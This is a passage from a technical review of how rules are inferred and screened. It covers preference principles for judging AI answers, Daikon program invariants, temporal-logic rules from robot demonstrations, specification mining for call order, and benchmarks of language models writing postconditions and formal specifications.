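| Agreement between models on whether a principle applies | 82.8% | 80.9% |
| Agreement between models on which answer it favours | 72.2% | 73.0% |

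Guessing would reproduce 50% of the choices, and no method could reach 100% because people's choices are inconsistent. Even so, 64.5% leaves much unexplained. Some of that agreement may also come from the judge's own preferences rather than the principles, as the AlpacaEval result suggests.

The gains from refinement fit this suspicion. Refining the principles improved the judge's results by one percentage point, which is within the margin of error, and the majority vote's by almost four. The vote gained more because it depends only on the principles, whereas a judge can make up for a vague list with its own criteria for good answers.

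Refinement did little to make models apply the principles in the same way. When two models both judged a principle relevant, they disagreed about which answer it favoured about 28% of the time. This is partly noise, because a single model that applied the same principles twice gave the same vote only 80.5% of the time. Differences between models account for roughly 8 of the 28 percentage points. The other 20 are arguably a bigger problem for a reviewer, who would be approving a principle that the same model applies differently from one run to the next.

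Different lists of principles can fit the same data about equally well. On PRISM, DeepSeek reproduced 65.7% of the held-out choices using the principles it found, and GPT-4o-mini reproduced 66.0% using its own. DeepSeek's principles include showing understanding of the user's concern and paying attention to relationships, while GPT-4o-mini's include inviting the user to elaborate and giving practical advice about cash flow. A reviewer shown only one of these lists might well accept it as the explanation for people's choices. Findeis and colleagues warn that their method finds principles that correlate with those choices, not the reasons people had for them.

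### When principles conflict

Code usually has to satisfy every rule that applies to it. If a reviewer accepts three postconditions for `common`, the function has to satisfy all three. Principles for judging answers seldom work like this, because the better of two answers often does worse on some principles.

The three principles in the table would conflict in a seventh comparison where answer A uses a numbered list and answer B is shorter and gives an example. A majority vote would pick B by two to one, but a priority vote, which follows the most accurate principle that applies, would pick A. A reviewer could therefore approve all three principles without knowing which answer the system will prefer.

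Such conflicts are common in real data. With the original principles, Clifford and colleagues found that majority and priority votes picked different answers in about one comparison in six. The model judge differed from the majority vote in more than one in four, and its answers did not show how it had weighed the principles. They conclude that a list of principles is only part of a decision rule, and that researchers should evaluate it together with whatever applies it.

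One remedy would be to have people also review how the principles are combined. A decision tree seems suitable because it shows which principle to check first and what to do next. However, the trees that the researchers learned from the data did slightly worse than a majority vote, reproducing only 58.0% of held-out choices with the original principles and 62.3% with the refined ones.

They also proved that a tree is a very inefficient way to write down a majority vote. Suppose 29 principles each favour A or B. A branch can end in "A" only after finding 15 votes for A, because otherwise the unchecked votes could all go to B. That leaves at most 14 votes unchecked, so each such branch covers at most 2^14 of the 2^28 voting patterns that A wins. The tree therefore needs at least 2^14, or 16,384, branches that end in "A". Nobody could review a tree that large, even though the rule it represents,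 "count the votes", is easy to understand.

More practically, they suggest looking for comparisons where different ways of combining the principles, or different models, give different results. The approved list does not settle these cases, so people can examine them and revise the principles before anyone uses those principles to train a model.

### Accurate principles that nobody should accept

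A principle can describe people's choices correctly and still be a bad rule. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) found examples without asking a language model why people chose an answer. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, on the differences between the embeddings of the two answers in each pair. It learned 32 features for each dataset and described each pair with about four of them.

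A language model then looked at five pairs in which a feature was strong and described it in words. The researchers checked each description on 300 other pairs and dropped those that did not match. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, after accounting for the answer's length. On average across seven datasets, the features captured 67% of a specially trained preference model's improvement over guessing.

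On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. The strongest examples were correct refusals of toxic requests, where the competing answer was often unsafe. The rule "prefer the answer that does not refuse" therefore accurately describes how these users voted, but few developers would want to train on it. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on 1,000 of these comparisons and trained a model to score answers. Its accuracy on the safety part of a standard benchmark rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing gives 25%), and its other results hardly changed.

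Here the description alone revealed the problem. The problem was less obvious in another dataset, Community Alignment, where answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. When the researchers read the comparisons, they found that the prompts had nothing to do with sustainability, so people apparently disliked the irrelevance. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. "Avoid sustainability" is therefore a spurious candidate rule, and would fail when a user asked about recycling. To catch it, a reviewer needs to see some of the comparisons behind it.

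### Whether people accept the right principles

Movva and colleagues asked three outside machine-learning researchers to rate 47 features that predicted people's choices. The raters found all 47 interpretable and 41 helpful. These ratings show that the descriptions made sense, but not whether the raters could have spotted a wrong one.

A better check used the reasons annotators wrote down when they made their choices. A language model judged that 60.4% of these reasons matched at least one feature present in the comparison, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random.

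*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) comes closest to testing acceptance itself. It reports two online experiments, one with 450 people choosing between actions in moral dilemmas and one with 449 people choosing films. Each person made 20 choices. After every choice, the software showed one group three statements it had inferred, such as "You prioritize moral integrity", and each person affirmed or removed each statement. A second group could change the strength of the statement, for example from "like" to "love". A third group only made choices.

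The researchers then predicted each person's choices with and without these corrections, always leaving out the choice they were predicting. Affirming and removing statements raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points for moral dilemmas. For films, accuracy fell by 0.7 points, which was not a significant difference. Changing the strength of the statements raised accuracy by 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. These figures come from settings that the researchers tuned afterwards on other participants. With the settings used during the experiment, affirming and removing statements raised accuracy by 1.8 points for dilemmas and 0.1 for films.

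In both experiments, people also compared two profiles of their own preferences and preferred the one that used their corrections. Among those who had affirmed and removed statements, the preference was more than twice as strong for films, where the corrections had not improved the predictions. A profile may look right to people because it is based partly on their own answers. Their approval did not reliably indicate whether it would predict their next choices.

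These participants were judging statements about themselves, an advantage most reviewers lack. Wojtowicz and colleagues do not report how often they affirmed incorrect statements. None of these studies gave reviewers a mixture of correct and incorrect principles and counted how many of each they accepted, so the error rate of human review of principles is still unknown.

### Rules from demonstrations

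People can interpret a principle in ordinary language differently, but a formula in temporal logic has an exact meaning, so software can evaluate it on a recording of what a robot did. Suppose three people each guide a robot arm as it moves a cup from a table to a cupboard while somebody stands nearby. The recordings give the positions of the arm, cup, cupboard door and person at every moment.

One way to infer rules from these recordings is to use Daikon's method with templates about time, such as "eventually _", "always _" and "not _ until _". In words, three of the surviving formulas might be:

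- Eventually, the cup is in the cupboard.
- The arm does not lift the cup until the cupboard is open.
- The arm always stays at least 0.4 metres from the person.

The figure of 0.4 is the closest the arm came to the person in any demonstration. Like the lower limit of 2 that Daikon reported for `common`, it may depend more on the examples, here on where the person happened to stand, than on what is safe.

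Many formulas hold in every demonstration but are useless, such as "eventually, the arm moves". Some methods therefore estimate how often a robot moving aimlessly would satisfy a formula. If it would do so half the time, three demonstrations would all satisfy the formula by luck one time in eight. For a formula it would satisfy one time in ten, the chance is one in a thousand, so that formula is much more likely to describe something the demonstrators were doing on purpose.

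All three may have opened the cupboard first on purpose, perhaps out of habit, even though the task didn't require it. A successful demonstration in which somebody lifted the cup first would eliminate the rule that the cupboard must be opened first, and a failed attempt, like the negative traces in *Mining Beyond the Bools*, could support it.

Accepted formulas also combine more simply than principles do, because the robot has to satisfy all of them. Software can often detect when no behaviour would satisfy two formulas at once, but it cannot determine whether the cupboard really has to be open first. Somebody who knows the task has to read the formula correctly and then decide that.

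## How false candidates arise and how common they are

A false candidate survives screening when none of the examples contradicts it. Suppose a rule fails on a share *p* of all inputs, and the tests are independent random draws from those inputs. The chance that the rule survives *n* tests is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Of 100 false rules that each fail on 1% of inputs, about 37 will survive 100 tests, and fewer than one will survive 500. Rules that fail less often are much harder to get rid of:

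| Share of inputs that break each rule | Survivors out of 100 after 10 tests | After 100 tests | After 500 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35 | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 |
| 1% | 90 | 37 | fewer than 1 |
| 0.1% | 99 | 90 | 61 |

The share of surviving candidates that are false also depends on how many false ones the tool proposed. Suppose it proposes 10 true rules and 1,000 false ones that each fail on 1% of inputs. After 100 tests, about 366 false rules remain with the 10 true ones, so 97% of the list is false. If the tool had proposed only 10 such false rules, the same tests would leave about four, or roughly a quarter of the list.

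*Quickly Detecting Relevant Program Invariants* (Ernst, Czeisler and colleagues, 2000) reports that Daikon tried about 5.5 million candidates on `tcas`, a C program of 136 lines. Test runs contradicted 99.6% of them, leaving 23,687. Daikon dropped 10,694 of these as possible coincidences and another 9,985 because other candidates implied them. It reported the remaining 3,008, about 22 per line of code.

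### Why real tests catch less

How quickly tests expose a false rule depends on how their inputs are chosen, and real tests are not drawn at random from everything a program might meet. The counting rule for `common` fails only when a value that both lists share occurs more than once in the first list. If each list holds four numbers drawn at random from 0 to 9, about 18% of tests break the rule, and 30 tests will almost certainly expose it. If the numbers come from 1 to 1,000, only about one test in 42,000 breaks it, and the rule has a nearly 80% chance of surviving 10,000 tests. A programmer who types in only short lists without repeats will never expose it.

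Tests in the same suite also tend to share set-up code, so they repeat the same conditions. *Are My Invariants Valid?* (Hellendoorn, Polozov and colleagues, 2019) describes a C# method that adds a number to a counter. The test suite calls this method many times, but never twice on the same counter. Daikon therefore inferred that the counter is always zero when the method starts and equals the added number when it returns.

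False candidates can also arise when a tool counts the same value repeatedly. When Ernst and colleagues ran an array-summing program on 100 random arrays, it reached the top of its loop 986 times. The array never changes inside the loop, but if Daikon counted every visit as new evidence, it reported that all the elements lie between −6,005 and 7,680. It did not report this at the start of the function, where it counted each array only once. The remedy was to count a value as new evidence only if the program had assigned the variable since the last visit.

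Comparing unrelated variables also produces unwanted rules. In `replace`, another C program, Daikon reported that the true-or-false flag `done` is less than the first character of the text `pat`. This is accurate, because the computer stores both as numbers, but useless. Daikon also reported that the array `lin` is less than the array `pat`, which compares their addresses in memory. The program's purpose does not require that order. Such rules may be true only because of how computers store data, or they may fail on another machine. Studies differ in whether they count the true ones as errors.

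### Measured rates

*A comparative study of programmer-written and automatically inferred contracts* (Polikarpova, Ciupa and Meyer, 2009) applied Daikon to 25 classes from sources such as standard libraries and student code. Programmers had already written some preconditions, postconditions and invariants for these classes. Daikon inferred more than 19,500 clauses, of which about a third were incorrect or irrelevant. It produced about five times as many relevant clauses as the programmers had written, but missed about 40% of theirs, which a reviewer could not recover just by deleting Daikon's bad clauses.

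Hellendoorn and colleagues found a much higher share of bad rules. They ran Daikon on seven C# projects, using the projects' own tests, and picked five methods from each. Two experienced programmers judged each of the nearly 500 resulting rules. They rated 31.7% valid, 42.6% invalid and 25.7% irrelevant, meaning the rule mentioned no variable with any role in the method. They called a relevant rule invalid only when they had convincing evidence against it, so the valid share is probably slightly too high. About 17% of the valid rules were useless, mostly because they stated that a value stayed the same when the method never touched it.

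Arvan and colleagues compared 50 rules from Daikon with 50 from Oca, the tool that gets its candidates from a language model. The rules came from 19 methods in six Java projects. One researcher rewrote Daikon's rules as Java expressions and removed any mention of which tool had produced each rule. Two others judged whether each rule followed from the code and the programmer's evident intention, or merely held in the test runs. The team classed 38 of Daikon's rules and 9 of Oca's as spurious.

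The blinding was imperfect. About a quarter of Oca's rules on these projects call the project's own methods, which Daikon's rules cannot do, so the reviewers could sometimes have guessed the source. They disagreed on 11 of the 100 rules, and a third author settled those. Since the paper has only three authors, that author must also have removed the labels. Even if all 11 decisions had gone the other way, Daikon would still have had far more spurious rules. Samples of 50 are small, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because the plausible ranges for the true rates of spurious rules are roughly 63% to 86% for Daikon and 10% to 31% for Oca.

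| Study | Tool | Rules judged | What counted against a rule | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polikarpova and colleagues | Daikon | Over 19,500 | Incorrect or irrelevant | About a third |
| Hellendoorn and colleagues | Daikon | Nearly 500 | Incorrect or irrelevant | 68% |
| Arvan and colleagues | Daikon | 50 | Held only in the test runs | 76% |
| Arvan and colleagues | Oca | 50 | Held only in the test runs | 18% |

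Oca's low rate fits the earlier arithmetic, since Oca requests at most five candidates at each point and so starts with far fewer false ones. Access to the code also helps the model propose rules that the code satisfies.

The three rates for Daikon are harder to reconcile, though different definitions explain part of the gap. With the labels Hellendoorn and colleagues collected, the share of bad rules is 68% if irrelevant rules count as bad, 43% if they count as acceptable, and 57% if they are left out. Arvan and colleagues had no category for irrelevant rules, so a true but irrelevant rule could count as valid.

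The code also differed. Hellendoorn and colleagues argue that methods in large projects, unlike the self-contained library classes common in earlier research, depend on their surroundings in complicated ways that no realistic test suite fully captures.

One of the six Java projects, Hudi, accounts for 63% of all the rules that Daikon reported, but Arvan and colleagues deliberately spread their sample across projects and methods. The 76% is therefore not the chance that a rule picked at random from Daikon's full output is spurious. For three of the projects, they could run Daikon only on partial traces, which recorded the first five executions at each point and then only some of the later ones. A skipped execution might have contradicted a rule that Daikon reported.

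Adding tests can produce more incorrect rules, so the effect of tests is less simple than the survival formula suggests. For *Exploring the Link Between Test Suite Quality and Automatic Specification Inference* (2017), Chircop, Colombo and Micallef wrote a 1,549-line financial system, a specification for it and several sets of tests. With 37 tests, Daikon found 49% of the properties in their specification and proposed 982 incorrect rules. With all 140 tests, it found 98% of the properties and proposed 2,340 incorrect rules. The extra tests ran parts of the program that the smaller set had not reached, and Daikon proposed both correct and incorrect rules about those parts. Whichever tests they used, between 67% and 72% of Daikon's rules were incorrect.

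They counted a rule as correct only if it was neither narrower nor broader than the intended property, so `amount >= 35.0` was incorrect for a method that should accept any deposit from zero upwards. An average of these rates would have no clear meaning, because the researchers measured different things in different programs.

### Screening with generated tests

The tests that Chircop and colleagues added contradicted old candidates but also produced new ones. A screening tool can instead keep the list of candidates fixed and look for tests that violate them. *Adversarial specification mining* presents DICE, a tool that does this for rules in temporal logic. DICE infers rules from the existing tests, then searches for runs that violate them. Those runs use the program in ways that the existing tests missed.

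Language models can write such tests, though with modest results so far. Arvan and colleagues summarise work by Balestra and colleagues (2026), who used model-written tests to screen rules inferred by another tool. The tests removed at most 12% of the invalid rules and raised the share of valid rules by up to 7%, without reducing the number of correct rules the tool found.

Adding more tests of the same sort brings diminishing returns. Ernst and colleagues found that enlarging a small test suite greatly improved Daikon's output, but beyond a certain size, the number and choice of added tests made little difference. One would expect this if the later tests mostly repeat conditions that the earlier ones covered.

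A test of correct code cannot contradict a true postcondition if the function is meant to accept the test's input. Generated tests may use inputs that the function isn't meant to accept. If a test calls `common` with a list that mixes numbers and text, it contradicts the precondition that both lists contain only numbers, and the tool will discard a rule that callers need. Tests that people write to confirm that a program rejects bad input can have the same effect. When the code is faulty, even a test with valid input can eliminate a correct rule, as happened with the faulty version of `common`.

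### Screening without new tests

On `tcas`, Daikon's statistical threshold removed 45% of the candidates that had survived the tests. Thresholds also remove some good rules, especially where a program point has few recorded values. Ernst and colleagues tested three C programs with a different count of the evidence, in which a value was new whenever it differed from the previous one. Daikon then reported 23 rules that it had previously left out, and the researchers judged four of them relevant to a programmer, a small loss from a total of about 5,000 rules. No threshold can detect a bias that all the tests share, such as starting each time with a fresh counter.

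A tool can also avoid comparing unrelated variables. Ernst and colleagues used an analysis called Lackwit, which treats two variables as comparable only if they can hold the same value or values that interact somewhere in the program. This cut the number of rules Daikon reported to 55% of the original. In principle, it can also remove true rules. For example, when a program adds up an array of positive whole numbers, its loop counter never exceeds the running total, but Lackwit treats the two as unrelated, so Daikon never checks that rule. The researchers found few such losses, if any, in real code, and the rules removed from the program `replace` seemed irrelevant to most programming tasks.

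Hellendoorn and colleagues trained a neural network to classify rules as valid or invalid from the code of the methods they describe. They needed thousands of labelled examples, so they automated the labelling. They ran a random tenth of a project's tests, inferred rules from that run, and repeated this 100 times. They labelled a rule valid if it held in every run, and invalid if some runs supported it but others contradicted it. The invalid examples were therefore plausible mistakes, like those a tool makes when it has too few tests.

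The evaluation used the rules that people had judged by hand, excluding irrelevant ones. Given one valid and one invalid rule, the network ranked the valid one higher 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A version that saw only the rule, without the method, did so 61% of the time. One rule required that a file stream never be null. This is usually a safe assumption, but the method began by checking whether the stream was null, so its author must have expected that it could be. The version without the method ranked this rule in the top 20%, while the full network ranked it in the bottom half.

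The automatic labels were wrong for nearly 30% of the rules that people judged invalid, because no test in the project contradicted those rules. So the network learned something useful from noisy data. Measured against the automatic labels alone, reading the method improved the rankings by at most three percentage points, which understates the benefit. The network ranks rules without removing any, so the number of correct rules missed depends on how far down the list a reviewer reads. It also cannot recognise irrelevant rules, which made up 37% of the hand-judged rules of the types it covers.

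### Rules about the order of calls

Two calls may often occur together even though a program doesn't need to make both. Le Goues and Weimer, in *Measuring Code Quality to Improve Specification Mining*, give the example of `hasNext`, which checks whether any items are left, and `getNext`, which fetches one. A program may call `hasNext` and never call `getNext`. They therefore consider a rule about order false if a correct program can break it.

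By that definition, most inferred rules about order have been false. A 2009 comparison by Le Goues and Weimer, in *Specification Mining With Few False Positives*, covered four methods for finding rules of the form "*b* must follow *a*" in seven Java programs, with 866,000 lines of code in total. The last column counts the places where the programs broke one of the true rules:

| Method | True rules | Spurious rules | Share spurious | Violations found |
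|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency alone | 13 | 2,508 | 99% | 50 |
| Frequency and error handling | 68 | 567 | 89% | 426 |
| Code quality, balanced setting | 49 | 107 | 69% | 740 |
| Code quality, strict setting | 20 | 1 | 5% | 265 |

The frequency method, like the tool that Ammons and colleagues built, assumes that common behaviour is usually correct. It reports only rules that the code sometimes breaks, because a rule that the code always follows cannot expose a bug in it. The survival formula does not apply to these candidates because they have already failed on some examples. Adding error handling helps because programmers often make mistakes in code that runs only after something goes wrong.

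The last two methods give more weight to code that seems trustworthy. In `ptolemy2`, a Java program for design modelling, one true rule is that `doneReading` must follow `getReadAccess`, and a spurious one is that `isEvaluated` must follow `isConstant`. Ranking by frequency alone put them close together. A tool that predicts which paths a program will take gave an average likelihood of 39% to the paths that follow the true rule and 4% to the paths that break it. Rarely used paths get less testing, so these violations are probably bugs. For the spurious rule, the paths that break it were more likely than the paths that follow it, at 58% compared with 31%.

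Le Goues and Weimer combined such predictions with measures of how recently the code had changed, how readable it was and whether it had been copied from elsewhere. The predicted frequency of a path was the most informative measure, while the experience of the last person to edit the code made no detectable difference.

The strict setting produced only one false rule among 21, but it found only 20 true rules, compared with 68 for the method that used error handling. Because its 5% rate depends on that single false rule, wrongly rejecting one more would have doubled it. The balanced setting also found fewer true rules than the error-handling method, but those rules exposed more violations. In the later study, which covered more than 1.5 million lines, the rates were 63% for the balanced setting and 3% for the strict one, which again produced a single false rule. People also had to label rules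 as true or false before the software could learn how much weight to give each measure. Le Goues and Weimer checked for overfitting by splitting these labelled rules at random, which is an easier test than applying the method to an unfamiliar program.

Gabel and Su (2012), in *Testing Mined Specifications*, screened rules about the order of calls by breaking them. If a rule requires one call to come before another, their tool delays the earlier call until after the later one and runs the program's tests. In one program, delaying a call to `reset` until after `execute` caused a crash, which is evidence that the order matters. In another, two calls that set different attributes of a file worked in either order, so the rule was unnecessary.

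They tried this on 7,848 rules from ten Java programs:

- For 4,303 rules, the tests passed even though the program had broken the rule.
- For 1,845, the program crashed before the tool could complete the reordering.
- The tool found no way to break another 963.
- It kept the remaining 737 as probably true.

The tool classed all but the last group as probably false, although Gabel and Su acknowledge that the evidence from early crashes is weak. Some programs crash early because they contain a check that enforces the rule in question.

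Weak tests can also cause the tool to reject a true rule, because they may pass a program that the reordering has broken. Gabel and Su examined 25 randomly chosen rules from the 4,303 rejected and found no mistakes. That result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 11%, which would mean the tool had discarded nearly 500 true rules.

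## Testing whether a candidate is too strong, too weak or copied from faulty code

A rule that passes screening may still permit almost any output, or it may describe a bug. Running the program won't reveal either problem, because the program satisfies the rule in both cases. Detecting either one requires comparing the rule with outputs that people trust.

### Soundness and completeness on trusted examples

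A trusted example is an input together with its correct output. Lahiri recommends two measurements that use such examples and do not need the code. A rule is sound on the examples if it accepts every correct output. To measure completeness, software alters the correct outputs and counts how many of the altered ones the rule rejects:

completeness = altered outputs rejected ÷ altered outputs tried

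A rule needs to do well on both soundness and completeness, because a rule that accepts everything is sound but has a completeness of zero, and one that rejects everything has a completeness of 100% but is not sound.

Take the call `common([5, 3, 2, 8], [3, 2])`, whose correct result is `[2, 3]`, and five altered results:

| Result | Change | Membership rule | Counting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[2, 3]` | None | Accepts | Accepts |
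| `[2]` | One value missing | Accepts | Accepts |
| `[]` | Both values missing | Accepts | Accepts |
| `[2, 3, 5]` | A value that is not shared | Rejects | Rejects |
| `[3, 2]` | Wrong order | Rejects | Rejects |
| `[2, 2, 3]` | A repeated value | Rejects | Rejects |

On this example both rules are sound and have a completeness of 3/5. But for the lists `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`, only the counting rule rejects the correct result, `[1]`. The counting rule is therefore too strong for some inputs and too weak for others. The rule `ret == sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))`, which requires exactly the shared values in ascending order, accepts both correct results and rejects all five altered ones.

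The 60% score depends on which alterations the software tries. The membership rule would score zero if the software only removed values, and 100% if it only added values that the lists do not share. Lahiri therefore wants alterations that resemble the mistakes people and AI systems make. An altered output can also be correct. If the docstring of `common` did not ask for sorted results, `[3, 2]` would be a correct answer, and a good rule would accept it.

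### The specification that experts called strong

The Dafny specification that expert reviewers labelled "strong" has the same weakness as the membership rule. Its main clause is:

```
forall x :: x in result ==> (InArray(a, x) && InArray(b, x))
```

The arrow `==>` means "implies", so the clause limits which values the function may return without requiring it to return any. Replacing `==>` with the two-way `<==>` fixes the problem.

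A computer cannot evaluate this clause by running it, because `forall x` covers every integer. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) uses Dafny's proof tool instead. The method replaces the function's body with one that returns a fixed answer for fixed inputs, then checks whether Dafny can prove that the answer satisfies the specification. For the arrays `[3, 4, 5, 6]` and `[5, 7, 4, 10]`, the proof succeeded for the correct answer, `[4, 5]`, and failed for the wrong answer `[6]`, but it also succeeded for the wrong answers `[4]` and `[5]`. The specification's completeness score was 0.6.

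Lahiri's tool could handle 64 of the 153 specifications in the collection. With a few exceptions, those the experts labelled "strong" scored above 0.66 and those labelled "weak" scored below it. One exception was a specification for finding the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. It required only that no difference exceed the result, so any large enough number would satisfy it.

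The tool also rejected some correct specifications because the trusted examples were wrong, so those examples need checking too. For instance, somebody had copied the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125.

A failed proof can mean that the specification rejects the output, or only that the proof tool failed to find a proof that exists. Lahiri argues that the second is unlikely, because the tool has just proved the same specification for the correct output and only one value has changed. The problem is more serious in Rocq, a proof assistant where a person or a language model has to write the proof. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), six models wrote Rocq specifications for the 164 HumanEval problems. The best, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote 46 (28%) that passed on all the correct and altered outputs. But the same model could prove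 that specifications written by experts accept the correct outputs for only 50 of the 164 problems. The 28% may therefore reflect the difficulty of writing proofs as much as the quality of the specifications.

### Rules written from documentation

Researchers who have access to code can measure a rule's completeness by testing it on faulty programs instead of altered outputs. For *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write hundreds of solutions to each HumanEval problem and kept those that failed the tests in different ways. They measured a rule's completeness as the share of these programs that it rejected.

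GPT-4 then wrote postconditions from the docstrings alone. When the prompt asked for a rule covering the whole function, 63% of the rules were sound on the tests, and the sound ones rejected 85% of the faulty programs on average. When the prompt asked for a simpler rule about one aspect of the function, 77% were sound, but the sound ones rejected only 52%. Many of the simpler rules checked the type of the result, such as whether it was a whole number. Rules with such a check rejected 27% of the faulty programs, compared with 89% for rules that equated part of the result with a calculation.

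Endres and colleagues also tried the method on 525 real Java bugs from the Defects4J collection. GPT-4 and a smaller open model, StarChat, each wrote ten postconditions for every function that a repair had changed. A bug counted as detectable if at least one postcondition passed every test on the repaired version and failed a test on the faulty one. By this standard, 64 bugs (12%) were detectable. One was in a function that wraps text to a given width. GPT-4 turned the documented maximum line length into a postcondition without seeing the code, and the faulty function violated it by producing longer lines.

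The 64 bugs are a promising early result, but they are the combined total for two models and two prompts. The best single combination detected 47. The researchers also needed the repaired code to identify the useful postconditions. Only 39% of the best combination's postconditions were sound on the tests, so a programmer without the repaired code would have faced many false alarms.

GPT-4 detected 47 bugs when the prompt included the faulty code and 35 when it did not. The code showed which operations were available, and the comments often left out details. Faulty code can therefore help a model write a useful rule, though it can also mislead the model.

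### What newer models achieve

Newer models still write many rules that are sound but incomplete. *POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) tested five models on 420 functions from real Python and Java projects. The two strongest were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both with reasoning switched on. A set of postconditions counted as sound if it passed the project's tests. It counted as complete only if it also rejected every faulty version of the function, about 24 on average, which is a much stricter standard than an average score.

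| What the model saw | GPT-5: sound | GPT-5: complete | Claude: sound | Claude: complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation only | 43% | 18% | 59% | 15% |
| Code only | 49% | 29% | 65% | 23% |
| Both | 52% | 30% | 65% | 24% |

Claude's rules were sound more often than GPT-5's but complete less often. For a function that computes the distance between two points, Claude required the result to be non-negative, and zero only when the points are the same. These rules are correct but do not determine the distance between two different points, so a faulty version that added 1 to the sum of squares whenever the points differed satisfied all of them. Zhang and Zhai examined 50 such cases by hand and found that 78% of the omissions concerned the returned value, often a single number or other simple value.

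Of 50 unsound sets examined, more than half misused the specification notation, and another third required something that neither the code nor the documentation supported. For instance, Claude took a comment that a function "doesn't handle signed values" to mean that the result is never negative. A short guide to the notation raised Claude's share of sound sets from 63% to 81%, but its share of complete sets only from 21% to 28%.

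A sound postcondition can also look too strong if nobody has written the precondition that goes with it. In one case from *Beyond Postconditions* (2025), GPT-5 wrote a useful postcondition for the function `compute_angles`, but an automatic checker then reported a violation for the inputs −1, −1 and −1, which the function was never meant to accept. The paper argues that such reports can distract developers from the real bug.

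Results vary a good deal with the task. In *CodeSpecBench*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 500 real issues from Python projects, each with a description and the relevant code. As in the Defects4J experiment, the rules had to accept the repaired version and reject the faulty one. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, managed this for 20.2% of the issues. Unlike GPT-4, the models were told what was wrong, but their rules had to cover every function involved in the issue and include preconditions.

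Rates are higher for self-contained programming problems. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed all the tests for 78% of its problems, GPT-5.3-Codex for 58% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51%. Without the tests that a specification should reject, the figures would have been 82%, 77% and 59%. So about a fifth of all GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications accepted every valid example but also accepted something invalid. (*Verus-SpecGym* uses "soundness" and "completeness" the other way round.)

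Telling the model how its rules performed helps with incompleteness. *SpecMind* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested this on HumanEval problems with Llama 4 Scout, a small open model. After each attempt, the model received feedback on whether its rule was sound and whether it caught all the faulty programs. With one attempt and no feedback, 73% of its rules were sound, and completeness averaged 36%. With up to 12 attempts, the figures were 99% and 90%. The final score used the same kind of information as the feedback, so part of the gain may come from fitting the rules to those particular faulty programs. The gain was smaller on 384 faulty solutions to contest problems. Ten attempts with feedback produced rules that distinguished 39.6% of them from correct solutions, compared with 27.9% for ten independent attempts without feedback.

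One of these problems is to find the largest number in a list that occurs at least as many times as its own value, or return −1 if there is none. Under a simpler form of feedback, Llama kept writing rules that began "the result is −1, or", which a function that always returned −1 would satisfy. Only the method that let the model explore before submitting produced the missing condition, that −1 is allowed only when no number qualifies.

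Altered programs can also reveal weak specifications for proof tools. *MutDafny* (2025) makes small changes to a Dafny program and checks whether the proof still succeeds. If it succeeds after a change that alters what the program does, the specification is too weak to rule out the new behaviour.

### When the model sees code that may be faulty

Most of these experiments test whether a rule accepts correct code and rejects faulty code. In practice, the person who wants a specification often does not know whether the code is correct. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with 1,403 human-written C programs for 500 programming-contest problems. 500 of the programs were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. Each model received the written requirement and one program, with no indication of whether the program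 was correct. The model then wrote a specification in ACSL, a notation for specifying C programs, and a tool called Frama-C tried to prove that the program met it.

The proof of a faulty program should fail, because the program does not meet the requirement that a faithful specification describes. But a proof can also fail because the specification is wrong, or because Frama-C cannot finish within 30 seconds. To tell these cases apart, Wang and colleagues ran each program on up to 40 contest tests, preferring those it was known to fail, while another tool checked the specification. They could then count the wrong outputs that the specification accepted and the right outputs that it rejected.

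These are the results for GPT-5.5, the strongest of the three models, on the 903 faulty programs:

| Label | Proof | Result on the tests | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Fails | Rejects more than 40% of wrong outputs | 235 |
| Wrong | Fails | Accepts at least 60% of wrong outputs | 156 |
| Misled | Passes | Does not meet the conditions for "weak" | 27 |
| Weak | Passes | Accepts at least 60% of wrong outputs and rejects at most 10% of right ones | 6 |
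| Other | Either | Too few usable results, or too many time-outs | 303 |
| Invalid | Not attempted | The specification is not valid ACSL | 176 |

GPT-5.5 wrote a specification classed as correct, meaning faithful to the requirement, for only 26% of the faulty programs. GPT-5.4-mini did so for 25% and DeepSeek-v4-pro for 24%. GPT-5.5 wrote valid ACSL much more often than the other two models, but this hardly increased the number of faithful specifications.

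The 26% could be too low because some specifications in the large "other" group may be faithful. GPT-5.5 tends to write elaborate specifications with extra functions and axioms, which the tool that checks them during a run often cannot handle. People who examined 50 of GPT-5.5's specifications labelled 15 correct and 2 "other", while the software labelled 7 correct and 13 "other". Half of that sample had passed the proof, but fewer than 5% of all GPT-5.5's valid specifications had, so the sample's proportions do not apply to the whole set. If all 303 specifications in the "other" group were faithful, the share would rise from 26% to 60%.

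The figure could also be too high, because a specification can be labelled "correct" without accepting right outputs. A specification that rejected every output would fail the proof, reject all the wrong outputs and receive the label.

### Specifications that copy the bug

The proof passed for 33 faulty programs. Wang and colleagues classed 27 of the specifications as misled, meaning that they described what the faulty code did instead of what it was required to do, and the other 6 as weak.

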